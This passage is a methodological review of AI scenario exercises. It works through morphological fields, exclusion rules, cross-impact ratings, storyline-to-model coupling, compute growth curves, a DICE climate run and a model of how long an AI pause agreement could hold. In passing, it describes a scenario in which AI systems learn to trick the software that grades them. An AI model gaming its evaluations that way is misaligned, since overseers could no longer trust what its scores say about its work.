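Several groups have applied some or all of these steps to AI, from listing factors to choosing a few scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that estimated the growth of effective compute, has described its procedure in the most detail, so an outsider can redo part of it and see how much each step contributed.

### From 25 factors to nine

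The Centre's team, which worked from August 2024 to April 2025, wanted more dimensions than a two-axis grid allows and cited Norway's defence planning as an example of how to get them. The team first listed 25 factors that could change big decisions, such as those on AI investment or international agreements, though its published lists contain only 22. It then kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It dropped "upstream" factors, which mattered mainly through their effect on others, and "downstream" factors, which mostly followed from others.

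Each remaining factor is a yes-or-no question:

| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined desk tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated R&D | AI can make all of AI research and development at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
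| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Open weights | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 operations |
| US–China race | Both governments run huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on advanced AI |

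The nine factors have two states each, which gives 2^9 = 512 configurations. Several of the definitions contain a number that observers could check, which is rare in this kind of work.

The filter removed compute and deployment. The team classed chip supply as upstream because a shortage mainly delays automated research, and the number of AI users as downstream because it depends largely on what the systems can do. Algorithms appear only indirectly, through automated R&D. The field therefore can't distinguish a chip shortage from a research stall with plentiful chips, although a government would respond to the two quite differently.

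In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, some discarded factors reappear in the finished stories. Nervous investors and a shortage of training data hold back progress in the scenario called Plateau, and an ending called Hot War includes an invasion of Taiwan. The tests covered only the nine remaining factors, so they couldn't show whether these events were compatible with everything else in the stories.

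The nine are also less independent of one another than the team hoped. The team says that large-scale misuse could make an arms race or a treaty more likely, and that open weights make it harder for one developer to keep a lead. Cross-impact balances could use such statements directly, but a procedure that only deletes combinations cannot.

### Four exclusions, applied literally

The Centre for Future Generations examined pairs and triplets of states and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Nine yes-or-no factors have 144 pairs of states and 672 triplets. The Centre lists four exclusions, with codes, and doesn't indicate whether they are examples or the complete list. The classification in the last column is based on the reasons it gives:

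| Excluded combination | Reason given | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No automated R&D, no scalable alignment | Alignment is a less critical concern when AI is weaker | Irrelevance |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no safety agreement | While companies lead AI development, the first two can't both be true | Implausibility, or contradiction if the front-runner is American |
| Open weights, no guardrails | Worlds where open models are misused matter more for policy | Irrelevance |
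| US–China race, no automated R&D | AI would probably not become a security priority without such gains | Implausibility |

The exclusions fall into separate groups of factors, so the number of surviving configurations is the product of the numbers surviving in each group. Automated R&D, alignment and the race have eight combinations, of which five survive. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement also have eight, of which seven survive. Open weights and guardrails have four, of which three survive, and both states of useful agents remain. This gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 configurations, or 41 percent of the 512 in the field. Tom Ritchey's typical exclusion rates of 90 percent or more would have left at most about 50.

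The Centre excluded 126 configurations because they seemed less useful to policymakers. If it had kept them, 336 would have survived. Usefulness is a legitimate reason to leave configurations out of a publication, but it is a judgement about readers and would be clearer as a separate step after the consistency test.

The Centre's explanation of the third exclusion doesn't match the printed code. The Centre writes that it left out worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. Those would be worlds with open weights and working guardrails, but the code excludes open weights without guardrails, where one would expect the misuse. Each version removes one of four combinations, so the total is 210 either way, but 70 of the 210 configurations would differ. The definition of guardrails adds to the confusion because it covers safeguards in closed models and biological design tools but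 not in open models, which this exclusion concerns.

The second exclusion also contains a mismatch. The Centre defines a narrow US lead as less than one year, but its explanation of the exclusion describes the US as at least one year ahead. The explanation is presumably the mistake, because an American front-runner is compatible with a US lead of more than a year. Under the original definition, the exclusion makes sense if the front-runner is American, since no developer can be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of the best Chinese developer. But the front-runner could be Chinese. The leading American company would then be behind, which literally counts as less than a year ahead. Without a safety agreement, the exclusion also removes this scenario, though European governments might want to prepare for it.

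The first exclusion deletes every world without automated R&D in which alignment is unsolved, so every remaining world without automated R&D has a robust solution to alignment. If alignment hardly matters without automated R&D, the team could have ignored the alignment factor in those worlds instead. The exclusion rules out the world of 2024, when AI had not tripled the speed of research and nobody knew a robust alignment method. The field therefore fails Geoffrey Coyle's test that some configuration should describe the present. Plateau is also hard to place in the field, because its AI systems often learn to trick the software that grades them.

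A simpler objection to the fourth exclusion is that two governments expecting automated research to be decisive might start racing before either has it.

The list also lacks some exclusions one would expect. In 84 of the 210 surviving configurations, AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do routine desk tasks of more than five steps. In 48, the US and China are racing for a decisive advantage while bound by a treaty that restricts advanced AI. The second combination is defensible if the race comes before the treaty, since the Centre treats each factor as something that has or hasn't happened. Excluding both combinations would leave 102 configurations. If the team did exclude them, the published list is incomplete.

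### From 210 configurations to ten endings

The team then grouped the remaining configurations. It asked which kinds of future its readers most needed and whether changing a factor within a group mattered for policy. One group was an escalating contest between the US and China, with automated R&D, a narrow American lead and no treaty. Under the published rules, 24 of the 210 configurations fit, and 12 of those include the government race. The team checked whether open weights or solved alignment would change the story enough to justify a separate scenario. If not, it covered those variations in other scenarios.

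This produced ten main narratives. The exclusions cut the list from 512 configurations to 210, a factor of 2.4, and grouping then cut it to ten, a factor of 21. The character of the scenarios therefore depends mostly on the grouping. The Centre gives principles for this step and one example, which ends with "parameters = …" where the values should be, but no rule that an outsider could apply.

Twenty experts from outside industry then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff more likely, so it wrote both endings. After DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive open models, it also rewrote one ending of its fastest scenario to include more developers in more countries. These changes probably improved the stories. They also moved them further from the 210 configurations, and the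 team doesn't report testing the results against its exclusions again. (It added curves for training compute to the scenarios, based on the finished narratives.)

The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre for Future Generations introduces them with just two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or many compete. This reduces the nine factors to something close to a two-axis grid, which is easier to explain, but readers can't look up which of the 512 configurations an ending represents.

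Plateau shows how a story can contradict its configuration even after the tests are over. Its two endings follow the same events until mid-2027, when a leading company finishes a training run with five times the compute of any earlier public model. In A Bright Winter, the result disappoints, investors leave, and AI becomes a modest everyday tool. In Decentralised Mayhem, the new system works reliably over long periods, a rival releases a comparable open model, and hackers exploit that model once its safeguards have been broken. The shared opening is a good way to show how the world reaches each ending, which a configuration alone can't do. But Plateau's baseline assumptions include a hard limit on what more compute can achieve, and the second ending exceeds it, so that ending needs a different configuration from the first.

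### Ratings in place of compatibility

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, started with a much larger field. It has 14 factors, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, who develops it, where, how widely it spreads and how well institutions govern it. Ten factors have three states and four have four, which gives 3^10 × 4^4 = 15,116,544 configurations. (Kilian and colleagues count 47 states, but these numbers add up to 46, as does their table of results.)

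Specialists in AI, risk and security, and people from online forums on AI safety, rated each state separately. They returned 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, meaning the effect on security and stability. Respondents gave the highest impact scores to a fast take-off, in which capabilities jump suddenly, and to an arms race.

Kilian and colleagues then filled each cell of their consistency matrix with the average of the two states' separate ratings. This average can't show whether the two states contradict each other. For example, respondents rated low AI capability at 27 percent likely and a fast take-off at 45 percent. The average is 36 percent, although the two are hard to reconcile and the chance of both can't exceed 27 percent. The ratings also don't behave like probabilities. The three possible arrival times for advanced AI (within 20 years, in 20 to 40, or later) received 42,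 66 and 43 percent, which add up to 151 percent.

The researchers report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones. But 46 states in 14 factors form only 981 distinct pairs across factors, so the 1,120 must include something else, perhaps duplicates or separate entries for likelihood and impact. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total how many pairs the researchers judged inconsistent.

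They then used k-means clustering, which sorts items with similar values into a chosen number of groups, to divide the pairs into four groups. These became scenarios ranging from Balancing Act, with the lowest impact, to Emergence, with the highest. The algorithm groups states that people scored similarly, but similar scores are no reason to expect states to occur together. In Accelerating Change, for instance, safety standards and governance are fairly good despite fierce geopolitical competition. Kilian and colleagues welcome such unusual combinations. These combinations may be worth exploring, but the procedure can't distinguish surprising ones from incoherent ones.

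The survey is still useful as a record of which developments worried people in 2022. The 79 people who rated likelihood could also have supplied a real consistency matrix by each judging 12 or 13 of the 981 pairs.

### The British scenarios and their revision

The first British edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), had the smallest field of the three. It grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level of use; and geopolitics. This limited the field to 32 combinations of extremes, but it tied together factors that can vary separately. For example, the "open access" extreme included many small developers, low compute requirements and a plentiful supply of chips, so a world with plentiful chips but only three companies able to use them at scale fits neither extreme.

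Testing each extreme against every other eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent and left 13. Experts then voted on these and chose five for being diverse and interesting. The paper doesn't list the excluded pairs. Four would be enough to reduce the 32 combinations to 13 if they linked the five factors in a chain, but many other sets of excluded pairs would also leave 13.

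The scenarios include no new action by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against them. They also exclude largely benign futures, so a department can't use the set to check whether its plans make sense if things go well. The pairwise test covered only the extreme values. Intermediate values were brought back later, so some of the final scenarios contain values that were never tested.

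For the revision of June 2026, the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption, because widespread use of AI need not mean widespread job losses. It moved constraints such as compute and data from access to capability, which partly untied the bundle described above. It also published a score from 1 to 5 for every factor in every scenario:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
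|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.) By these scores, the scenarios are reasonably varied. Adding up the steps between two scenarios on all six scales gives a distance of at most 24. The closest pair, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are 8 steps apart, and Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 apart.

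The office describes its methodology as unchanged but reports no new round of elimination or voting. Four of the five scenarios are adapted from earlier ones, with different scores. Open Frontier's capability fell from 3 to 1 to show a slowdown, and Transformation Economy's adoption rose from 3 to 5 because mass job losses require mass adoption. Take-Off's score for safety, now called security, dropped from 4 to 1, which nearly reverses it. The fifth scenario, Augmented Growth, is new and makes the set less gloomy. The office gives sensible reasons for these changes, and workshops and peer reviewers tested the stories. However, the cut from 32 combinations to 13 is not evidence for configurations that the office later changed by hand.

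The office describes in words how each factor relates to the others, instead of using a matrix. It expects more capable AI to be used more but also to be less secure, and it expects less secure AI to be used less. Capability therefore raises adoption directly but lowers it by reducing security, and the office doesn't say which effect is stronger. Its scenarios imply that the direct effect is, since Slow Burn combines weak AI and good security with low adoption, while Take-Off combines strong AI and poor security with high adoption. Putting numbers on these influences would make that assumption explicit and let readers reverse it.

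Users can narrow the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This suited its question about how the health system should use advanced AI, but it excluded both scenarios in which progress slows.

### Futures in order of speed

For the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) instead reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They describe four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They give no probabilities and consider all four plausible based on evidence up to October 2025.

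Because the scenarios lie along a single line, they can't contradict one another's logic the way mixed configurations can, and almost any outcome falls near one of them. They are also easy to compare with events. For example, a stall beginning after 2025 is no longer tenable. According to the Government Office for Science, by February 2026 leading models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours, and showed early signs of completing tasks that last weeks. The British revision has no stall scenario, since even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

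A single line hides causes. Hobbs and colleagues discuss compute, data, algorithms and the use of AI in AI development at length, but don't combine them into configurations. Progress could slow because power stations take too long to build or because larger models stop bringing worthwhile gains. A government could speed up progress by approving power stations in the first case, but would waste its money doing so in the second.

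The scenarios do add detail on the results of progress. AI is scored from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, memory and physical manipulation, and each scenario has two variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" for continued progress. Nine abilities with five levels allow 5^9 = 1,953,125 profiles, of which the paper presents 12. Some of the others would be contradictory. Robotic intelligence, as the OECD defines it, draws on the full range of human abilities, so a top score there is hard to combine with poor vision. A consistency matrix would be useful for identifying such pairs.

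The four projects differ most in how they treat the main drivers:

| Project | Compute | Algorithms | Deployment | In place of a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Dropped as upstream | Through automated R&D | Dropped as downstream | Four coded exclusions |
| Kilian and colleagues | One possible accelerant | Research paradigm and new insights | How widely AI spreads | Average ratings for every state |
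| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Part of capability | Part of capability | A factor of its own | Relationships in words |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Discussed as an input | Discussed as an input | An influence on investment | None |

None of them varies compute, algorithms and deployment as three separate factors, and none includes a table of which states are compatible. Size hardly justifies leaving the tables out. The first British field would have needed only 40 cells and the Centre's 144, both fewer than the 176 that Johansen printed for Norway, although the revised British field would need 375.

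## Turning storylines into model inputs

Most of the AI scenarios described above consist of text and scores. The Centre for Future Generations also drew curves for training compute, but only after it had finished the stories. Numbers make a story more precise. Whether they also make it easier to check depends on the coupling, the procedure that ties the story to the inputs or outputs of a quantitative model. Four forms of coupling differ in what could show that the story is wrong:

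| Coupling | What happens | What could contradict the story |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Authors finish the story and then add numbers | A reader who compares the numbers with the text |
| Input | Modellers translate the story into inputs and run a model | Results that don't fit the story |
| Loop | Modellers run the model, writers revise the story, and modellers run it again | Results that don't fit, which the authors then have to resolve |
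| Calibration | Modellers adjust a model until it reproduces the story's own numbers | Nothing among the numbers used for the fit |

### The loop between writers and modellers

Researchers had already paired storylines with simulations, for example in the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000, when Joseph Alcamo set the practice out as a procedure in 2001. He built it around such a loop and called it story and simulation. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of how changes in ecosystems would affect people up to 2050, used the approach. Alcamo, van Vuuren and colleagues (2005), in *Methodology for Developing the MA Scenarios*, divide the work into 14 steps. In the first five, the organizers choose a small team to lead and a larger panel, mainly of scientists, to write. They interview future users and settle the questions that the scenarios should answer. The assessment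 interviewed about 70 leaders and decision-makers about their hopes and fears. The next six steps contain the loop:

6. The panel drafts the stories.
7. Modellers assemble their models and make trial calculations.
8. The panel revises the drafts and checks them for contradictions, partly by drawing up timelines.
9. Modellers translate the stories into inputs and run the models.
10. The panel rewrites the stories in light of the results.
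11. Modellers adjust the inputs and run the models again.

In the last three steps, outsiders review the drafts, and the team revises and publishes them.

Modeling tests whether the stories are consistent, supplies figures, and sometimes reveals trends the writers hadn't expected. The stories cover what the models leave out. When the two disagree, either may be wrong. Alcamo and colleagues warn against deleting everything that looks contradictory, because some apparent contradictions are real but surprising connections. For example, they consider a story in which climate change cools parts of the lower atmosphere plausible, even though it sounds inconsistent.

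For AI, a model with a chip budget would reveal the shortage in the earlier example, in which research and deployment needed 60 units each and only 100 existed. The writers might keep 60 units for deployment and give research 40. But research may not accelerate on 40 units, in which case algorithms improve more slowly, AI services are less attractive, and deployment may need fewer than 60 units. The modellers then have to run the model again.

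Such a loop needs several rounds to settle, but the Millennium Assessment had time for only one, so nobody knows whether a second would have changed the stories again. The models weren't fully linked either. The assessment used five global models, plus two for biodiversity, and fed the output files of some into others. A food model projected how much food the world would grow, and a land model used those projections to estimate how climate change and poorer soils would alter yields. The estimates then went back into the food model. The assessment made this exchange twice. Another model, AIM, used the same assumptions about population, growth and technology but no results from the other models.

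The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) objects that the story-and-simulation approach seems designed for exercises in which a quantitative model already exists and the task is to match its assumptions to a story. This can distort the scenarios. If the model covers chips and revenue but not espionage, writers will get numbers for a slump in investment but none for the theft of an AI model, and the theft may look less important simply because the model leaves it out.

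### From words to numbers

Between steps 8 and 9, somebody has to decide how to turn the story's words into numbers. According to the IPCC, modellers often do this subjectively. Even a plain word such as "region" can mean part of a continent to one reader and part of a country to another.

The Millennium Assessment translated some words by a clear rule. If a story called mortality "high" or "low", the modellers used a trend in the upper or lower 20 percent of the available projections. An outsider can apply that rule and get nearly the same input. Other translations only ranked the scenarios. For instance, the scenario with the most intensive farming got the fastest improvement in crop yields, but the story didn't specify the rate. For AI, different readings of "fast" can produce very different inputs because growth compounds. Compute that triples every year grows 729-fold in six years, while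 compute that quadruples every year grows 4,096-fold.

Fuzzy sets, which Alcamo and colleagues mention as a semi-quantitative technique, make the translation more systematic. An ordinary set has a sharp boundary, so a growth factor of 2.99 might count as moderate and 3.00 as fast. In a fuzzy set, a number can belong to a word by degrees, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Modellers ask the people behind the story which numbers they had in mind for each word, and draw a curve from the answers. Suppose that "moderate" growth starts at a factor of 1, fits best at 2 and ends at 3, while "fast" starts at 2, fits best at 3.5 and ends at 5. If straight lines join these points, a growth factor of 2.6 belongs equally to both words:

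moderate: (3 − 2.6) / (3 − 2) = 0.4

fast: (2.6 − 2) / (3.5 − 2) = 0.4

Modellers can turn a word back into a number by averaging the three corners of its triangle to find the centre of gravity. This gives 2 for "moderate" and 3.5 for "fast". If the writers describe their scenario as 30 percent moderate and 70 percent fast, a weighted average gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 3.05.

The main benefit is that the writers, not the modellers, decide what their words mean and record those meanings. Two writers who agree on "fast" but draw very different triangles learn that they disagree. The weakness is that a single average hides a wide range. Over six years, the two ends of "fast" in this example give 64-fold and 15,625-fold growth, so modellers should run the ends as well as the centre.

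Climate researchers did this translation on a much larger scale for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which succeeded the IPCC's storylines of 2000. The five narratives describe a sustainable world, a middle road, regional rivalry, deep inequality and growth based on fossil fuels. Demographers turned each narrative into assumptions about fertility, mortality, migration and schooling, and calculated the resulting populations. Economists used those populations to project GDP, and energy and climate modellers took both as inputs. Projected world population in 2100 ranges from about 7 billion in the sustainable world to more than 12 billion under regional rivalry. Two teams that use the same published tables therefore start from the same population and GDP, even if they understand "regional rivalry" differently. Their emissions can still differ, partly because each team interprets what the narrative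 implies for energy and technology.

AI has no such shared tables. The narratives describe technical change as fast, slow or uneven, without a separate path for AI. An AI scenario could use the existing population projections, but it would need its own figures for compute, algorithms and deployment. The GDP projections are riskier to reuse, since a large AI boom would change GDP.

### A lookup table and its jumps

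Ross and Ross, whose simulated experts filled in a cross-impact matrix for Germany's energy transition, also had a language model translate the result into numbers. Ten simulated stakeholders first chose one pathway from the many that the matrix produced. Three simulated modelling experts then listed the quantities that an energy model would need and agreed on a number for each state of the factor behind each quantity. The translation is a lookup:

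x_d(t) = M_d(s_d(t))

Here s_d(t) is the state in year t of the factor that drives quantity d, and M_d is the table that gives a number for each state. Suppose medium policy stringency means a carbon price of €100 a tonne and high stringency means €250 (both figures are invented). The price then stays at €100 while policy is medium and jumps to €250 when it becomes high.

This method is fully traceable, because anyone with the table and the list of states can redo it. But the method itself produces the jumps. Ross and Ross smooth them in their graphs but leave them in the underlying data, and suggest that modellers interpolate if they need to. In the chosen pathway, policy stringency stays at medium through 2040, then a random draw moves it to high in 2045. An energy model given these inputs would respond to a sudden tightening of policy that has no cause in the story.

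The lookup can also produce numbers that don't add up. The simulated panel's figures for energy demand by sector, for example, don't have to sum to total demand, although users can correct this afterwards. A table of AI inputs could have the same problem. If physical compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute should grow by a factor of 12, so a table that gave 10 would be inconsistent. Automation also doesn't ensure that the text matches the numbers. Ross and Ross describe emissions as falling sharply after policy tightens in 2045, but their summary of the same pathway dates the decisive shift to 2035.

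Outsiders found the scenarios from Kosow's two projects hard to trace. Both projects also combined cross-impact balances (CIB) with simulation. In such projects, translating storylines into model inputs adds a step that outsiders have to follow.

Coupling also requires the matrix and the model to be consistent with each other, because they may rest on different assumptions about how the world works. In the earlier matrix for the three drivers, wider deployment hinders algorithms because it takes chips and engineers away from research. A model that gives research its own fixed budget has no such effect. If that model were used to run a scenario from the matrix, the results could undermine the reasoning that made the scenario consistent. Modellers can look for such conflicts before the first run by comparing the sign of each score in the matrix with the direction of the same influence in the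 model.

### Compute curves drawn after the story

The compute curves of the Centre for Future Generations show the largest training run completed in each year, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The starting point is 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 2024, the estimated size of the run behind Grok 3, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI. Each scenario has a yearly growth factor g and a slowing factor d, which stands for limits on power, chips, data and communication between chips. If growth runs at full speed in 2025 and the growth factor itself then shrinks every year,

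run in year t = run in year t − 1 × g × d^(t − 2025)

For Take-off, the fastest scenario, the yearly factors are 3.5, 3.15, 2.84, 2.55, 2.30 and 2.07. Their product is about 378, so the largest run of 2030 uses 378 × 4.6 × 10^26, or about 1.7 × 10^29, operations. The table gives the results for all five scenarios before adjustments for events in the stories. The last column uses another reading, in which only the growth shrinks. For example, a factor of 2.5 means growth of 150 percent, and 70 percent of that is 105 percent, so the next factor is 2.05.

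| Scenario | g | d | 2028 | 2030 | 2030, if only the growth shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 9.8 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 5.0 × 10^28 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 4.7 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 2.3 × 10^28 | 7.3 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^29 |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.7 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^29 | 2.9 × 10^29 |

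The two readings differ by a factor of 20 for Plateau. If the growth factor itself shrinks, it falls below 1 in 2028, and the largest run of 2030 is hardly bigger than that of 2024. This might suit the ending in which investors leave, but hardly the one in which companies race to build stronger cyber defences. The written rule is ambiguous, so anyone reusing the curves should take the growth rates from the Centre's year-by-year table instead of recalculating them.

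The choice of reading also determines whether Take-off stays within the Centre's own upper bound. The Centre cites Epoch AI's estimate that training runs of up to 10^29 operations will probably be feasible by 2030. Take-off exceeds this limit if the slowdown begins in 2026, but reaches only 9.3 × 10^28 if it begins in 2025. Exceeding the limit wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because it applies only to models trained from scratch, and further training of an existing model could exceed it. The limit may also be too low. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of today's largest. If "today's largest" means a model trained with about as much compute as Grok 3, that comes to 4.6 × 10^29 operations. Compute would then grow more slowly in the Centre's fastest scenario than if current trends simply continued.

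A more serious problem is that the Take-off curve contradicts the Take-off story. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which contains the complete stories, describes leading models in summer 2028 that have used more than 10^29 operations. The curve doesn't reach half of that in 2028 on either reading. Even growth of 3.5 times a year without any slowdown would give only 6.9 × 10^28. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, because the story counts a model's total compute, including many rounds of training after the first. But the Centre for Future Generations also assumes that training compute in Take-off grows more than fivefold a year. At exactly fivefold, it would pass 10^29 during 2028, so the story is consistent with that assumption, while the curve grows more slowly.

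Plateau has a similar mismatch. Its fivefold training run starts early in 2027, yet the curve's growth factor never exceeds 2.5. The Centre adjusts several other curves for events such as an invasion of Taiwan, but this run isn't on its list of adjustments.

The Centre's second set of curves, for the automation of AI research, relies on figures that conflict. The curves use scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. In the Take-off scenario, the score rises by 0.2 to 0.25 points a year through 2028, which gives at most 1.0 in 2025. But the Centre also gives this scenario a score of 1.21 at the end of 2025, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. Three more years of the same gains would bring the score to between 1.81 and 1.96 in 2028, although the Centre expects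 scores to level off by about 1.7 until superintelligent systems arrive.

The Centre presents the curves as illustrations and considers the comparison between scenarios more informative than any single value. The curves work for that comparison because the five scenarios keep the same order on both readings. Publishing the numbers also made it possible to find these mismatches, which text alone would have hidden, but the procedure did not require anyone to look for them. If a modeller had sent the Take-off curve back to the writers, the writers would have had to delay the 10^29 run or raise the growth rate.

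The Centre for Future Generations later planned to link its scenarios more closely to numbers, with a quantitative model and a dashboard that would match the scenarios to indicators such as world GDP and unemployment. In July 2026 it reported that it had worked on both, but named a policy report as the project's main output. For the report, it tested more than 40 policy options against all five scenarios and published the 20 that did well in every one. A team can run such a test using only the stories, so errors in the curves need not affect the results.

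### Two AI storylines in a climate model

A storyline can also set a model's inputs. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) did this in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, using DICE, a small and widely used model of the world economy and the climate. They started with two storylines, one in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information and communication technology (ICT) did, and another in which it sets off a new industrial revolution.

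To turn these storylines into inputs, they added an AI sector whose output speeds up productivity growth:

productivity growth = baseline growth + θ × (AI output − AI output implicit in the baseline) × A^(−β)

A is the current level of productivity. Because β is positive, the last term shrinks as A rises, which reflects the assumption that good ideas become harder to find. The parameter θ determines how strongly AI affects growth. AI also raises the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Ye and colleagues took the parameters for the ICT storyline from economists' estimates. They had little direct evidence for the industrial revolution storyline, so they chose values that produce growth similar to that of past industrial revolutions.

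The model then calculates what follows for the climate if policy stays weak:

| | DICE without AI | ICT storyline | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of GDP per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

The growth rates were chosen to fit the storylines, so they aren't evidence for either storyline. The emissions and warming are results, so a storyline can conflict with them. For example, a writer might want an industrial revolution storyline in which useful AI applications cancel out AI's own emissions without any new climate policy. By Ye and colleagues' calculation, those applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by around 90 percent, compared with about 28 percent in the ICT storyline. The writer could keep the story, but would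 have to explain how the applications achieve the 90 percent cut.

The results also cast doubt on the model's pairing of the industrial revolution with weak policy. The weak policy starts with an average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 and raises it by 2.5 percent a year, to about $43 in 2100. In the industrial revolution, each extra tonne emitted in 2100 does $4,107 of damage. Governments growing rich so quickly might not leave the price at about a hundredth of the damage. Ye and colleagues run stricter policies too, but in a loop, the writers would also have to decide when governments in this storyline change course.

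The model has no separate energy sector, so it can't test everything in the storylines. For example, if the AI boom needed more electricity than the world could generate, the model wouldn't show it. Ye and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times with different assumptions about AI's emissions and its help in adapting to climate change, but they conclude that the choice of storyline, which they tested less thoroughly, is a deeper source of uncertainty about warming.

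### A model fitted to its story

A modeller can also calibrate a model to a story by adjusting the model until it reproduces numbers taken from the story. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses judgements by the AI Futures Project to study how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The Project judges that, at full speed, progress from the Automated Coder (the point at which a leading company would rather give up its human programmers than AI coding) to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field would take 18 months. It puts the risk of catastrophe along the way at 75 percent, or about 40 percent if governments cap the risk each company may take. It also judges that the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

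The risk figure shows why such a fit can't support the story. Gan's model adds up the danger in every month to a total H and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A probability of 75 percent requires H = 1.39, so Gan scales the danger until the total is 1.39. If the AI Futures Project had judged the risk to be 25 percent, Gan would have scaled the danger to a total of 0.29, and the model would have fitted just as well. Gan also reports results for 25 percent. Gan similarly sets other parameters to match the 18 months, the 40 percent and the follower's position. The 75 percent in the story and the model comes from a single source, so its appearance in both is not independent confirmation.

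Gan separates the scenario's targets from assumed and fitted values in a table, and says that the numbers are not estimates of real risks. Readers can therefore trace where the numbers came from, but this doesn't make the AI Futures Project's judgements any more likely to be right.

The fitted model is still useful for working out what the judgements imply. Both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The agreement remains worthwhile for both sides until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, includes a five-year pause. On Gan's assumptions about what each country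 gains and what monitoring costs, a pause that long would need much better terms than those in the example. This calculation tests whether two parts of a plan fit together.

The model matches the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time only if the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. The AI Futures Project didn't supply that figure as an input, and nobody has measured it directly. Evidence could count against the story only through this figure. If it turned out to be 30 percent, either the judgements about the follower or Gan's equations would have to change.

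## Quantitative models of compute, algorithms and deployment

Gan built a model around one plan. Other researchers have modelled AI progress in general. Their equations were not fitted to a particular storyline, so a storyline coupled to one of these models can conflict with it. Three of these models are useful for AI scenarios. Epoch AI's GATE covers the world economy, and the AI Futures Model covers a leading AI company. A much smaller model from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, covers only the automation of AI research.

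All three draw partly on a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson divided AI research into tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. Each newly automated task speeds up research, so the next one is automated sooner. Sarma and colleagues point out that the automation parameters are uncertain and dominate the results, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model. Davidson's model originally predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

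### From investment to output and back

In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the world economy and tries to maximize people's consumption over time. The planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, research on hardware, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. Money spent on chips adds to a stock that wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30 percent a year:

yearly change in chip stock = spending on chips × hardware efficiency − 0.3 × chip stock

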